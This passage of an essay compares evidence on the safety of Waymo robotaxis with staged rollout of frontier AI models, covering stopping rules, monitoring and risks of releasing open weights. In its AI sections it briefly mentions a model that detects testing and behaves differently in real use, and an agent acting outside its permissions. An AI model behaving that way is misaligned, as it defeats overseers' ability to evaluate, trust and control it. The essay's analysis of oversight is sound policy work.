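The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two count different crashes, and Waymo also adjusts its baseline for the districts where its cars drive most. The adjusted human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco was 0.67, still 66% below the Phoenix baseline. At least for injuries, there is therefore more doubt about the size of the benefit than about whether there is one.

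*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects further objections. The engineer Phil Koopman noted that Waymo's cars drive about half of their California miles without passengers, so there are fewer people to hurt. That can't explain the whole difference, because crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened were also 82% less common. Others point to the remote staff who help the cars in confusing situations. Their help makes it harder to predict the safety of a larger fleet, which might have fewer helpers per car.

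Critics in New York argue that robotaxis should have to be safer than professional drivers, not the average motorist. In July 2026 their report claimed that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars. The researchers later retracted this analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). On the report's current page, *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, Open Plans calls Waymo's early record encouraging but still wants more miles of driving and a comparison with professional drivers. Waymo says no public data allow that comparison across a wide range of crashes.

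None of these studies establishes how Waymo's death rate compares with the US average. Waymo's total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. Zipper reports two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles, neither of them directly Waymo's fault. One researcher divided the miles by the deaths and got a worse rate than the US average. But with only two fatal crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about a sixth of that average to five times that average.

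That calculation is also unfair to Waymo. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, national statistics record one crash in 200 miles. If one of them is a Waymo, the calculation counts one crash in that car's 100 miles. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths, and Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about two billion miles.

### New software and school buses

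Waymo combines miles driven by many versions of its software. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since the next version could be much more dangerous. This is feasible for injuries, because the fleet drives millions of miles a week, and in four million miles Waymo's cars would have about three injury crashes, compared with about 15 for human drivers in the same places. If Waymo reset the count for deaths, it would almost never have enough evidence.

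Crash counts can also miss a fault that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...*, most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so the incidents it covered would not have triggered a stopping rule based only on injuries.

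### The cost of waiting

Keeping a safer product off the road also leads to deaths. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year. If driverless cars drove a tenth of those miles and had a 20% lower death rate than human drivers, they would prevent about 650 deaths a year. They would take two weeks to cover the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for. If the cars turned out to be 20% more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause about 25 extra deaths in those two weeks.

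By this calculation, a company that already has good evidence on injuries should expand instead of waiting for proof about deaths. A RAND study cited by Waymo similarly concluded that releasing a slightly safer car early prevents more harm than waiting years for a much safer one. But the calculation assumes that someone counts the deaths promptly and can take the cars off the road, and that crashes are independent. Because the cars share software, a bad update could make thousands of them dangerous on the same day. This is a good reason to send updates to a few cars first.

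### Releasing AI in stages

Developers of frontier AI also widen access in steps. They test a model themselves, invite outside specialists to attack it, and may offer it to selected customers before the public. If the model runs on the company's own computers, staff can monitor its use, add filters or withdraw it.

Evidence can build up much faster than in medicine. Suppose a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day and the developer sends 1% of them to a new model. After three days without a particular failure, the developer could be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one in a million conversations, provided staff would have noticed it. A drug company would need three million patients for the same result.

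Developers could also set precise stopping rules. Williams and colleagues' forecasts of misbehaviour in ChatGPT were mostly within a factor of five of the later rate, so a developer might pause a rollout if any rate exceeds five times its forecast. In their worst miss, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35. Under this rule, nine cases in the first 100,000 conversations would have triggered a pause, and that many would almost certainly have occurred. If the forecast had been right, the chance of a false alarm would have been less than one in 10,000.

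A developer could also pause when an agent acts outside its permissions, when one trick defeats every safeguard, or when new tests show that the model has crossed a capability threshold. Public commitments are seldom this specific. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk, and companies must show that they stay within it. AI developers mostly govern themselves, and they only loosely define the conditions they watch for and their planned responses. The newer European and Californian duties to report serious incidents don't specify when a rollout must stop.

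Delayed harm is as serious a problem for AI as it was for fialuridine. If a million people start using a model each day and a harm takes 30 days to appear, 30 million people will have used it before the first warning. A flaw that a coding model puts into its programs might go unnoticed for much longer, and withdrawing the model would not remove the flaw from software already installed.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. The developer cannot use a stopping rule to withdraw those copies later. It could first offer the model as a monitored service, but it would learn little from that trial about what people can do with an altered version. Publishing the weights therefore needs a larger safety margin than offering a service that the developer can switch off.

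Unlike a drug, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently in real use, so good results from early stages may not carry over. People who intend to misuse a model can also hide a weakness they have found until the full release.

If a developer releases a model every three months and a harm takes a year to understand, four successors will be in use by then. Some may share the fault, and the developer may have used the first model to write code or training data for the others. A drug company can change its next drug after a failed trial, but an AI developer on this schedule would learn of the failure too late to change those four models before release.

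Staged exposure limits harm only if the harm depends on how many people are exposed. The drug TGN1412 could injure only the six men who received it in the trial. If an AI model helped one user start an epidemic, restricting early access to 1,000 users would lower the chance of including such a person, but it would not make the epidemic smaller. For dangers like this, developers need to choose the first users carefully and test the safeguards before giving outsiders access.

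Delay has drawbacks for AI too. Patients, scientists and businesses lose whatever help the model would have given them, and a cautious developer may lose customers to a less cautious one. Developers can reduce these losses by choosing who gets access first. If a model is good at finding security flaws, the developer can first offer it to the companies that maintain widely used software, so they can repair the flaws while everyone else waits. This works only if they finish the repairs before a rival releases a similar model or someone publishes the weights of one.
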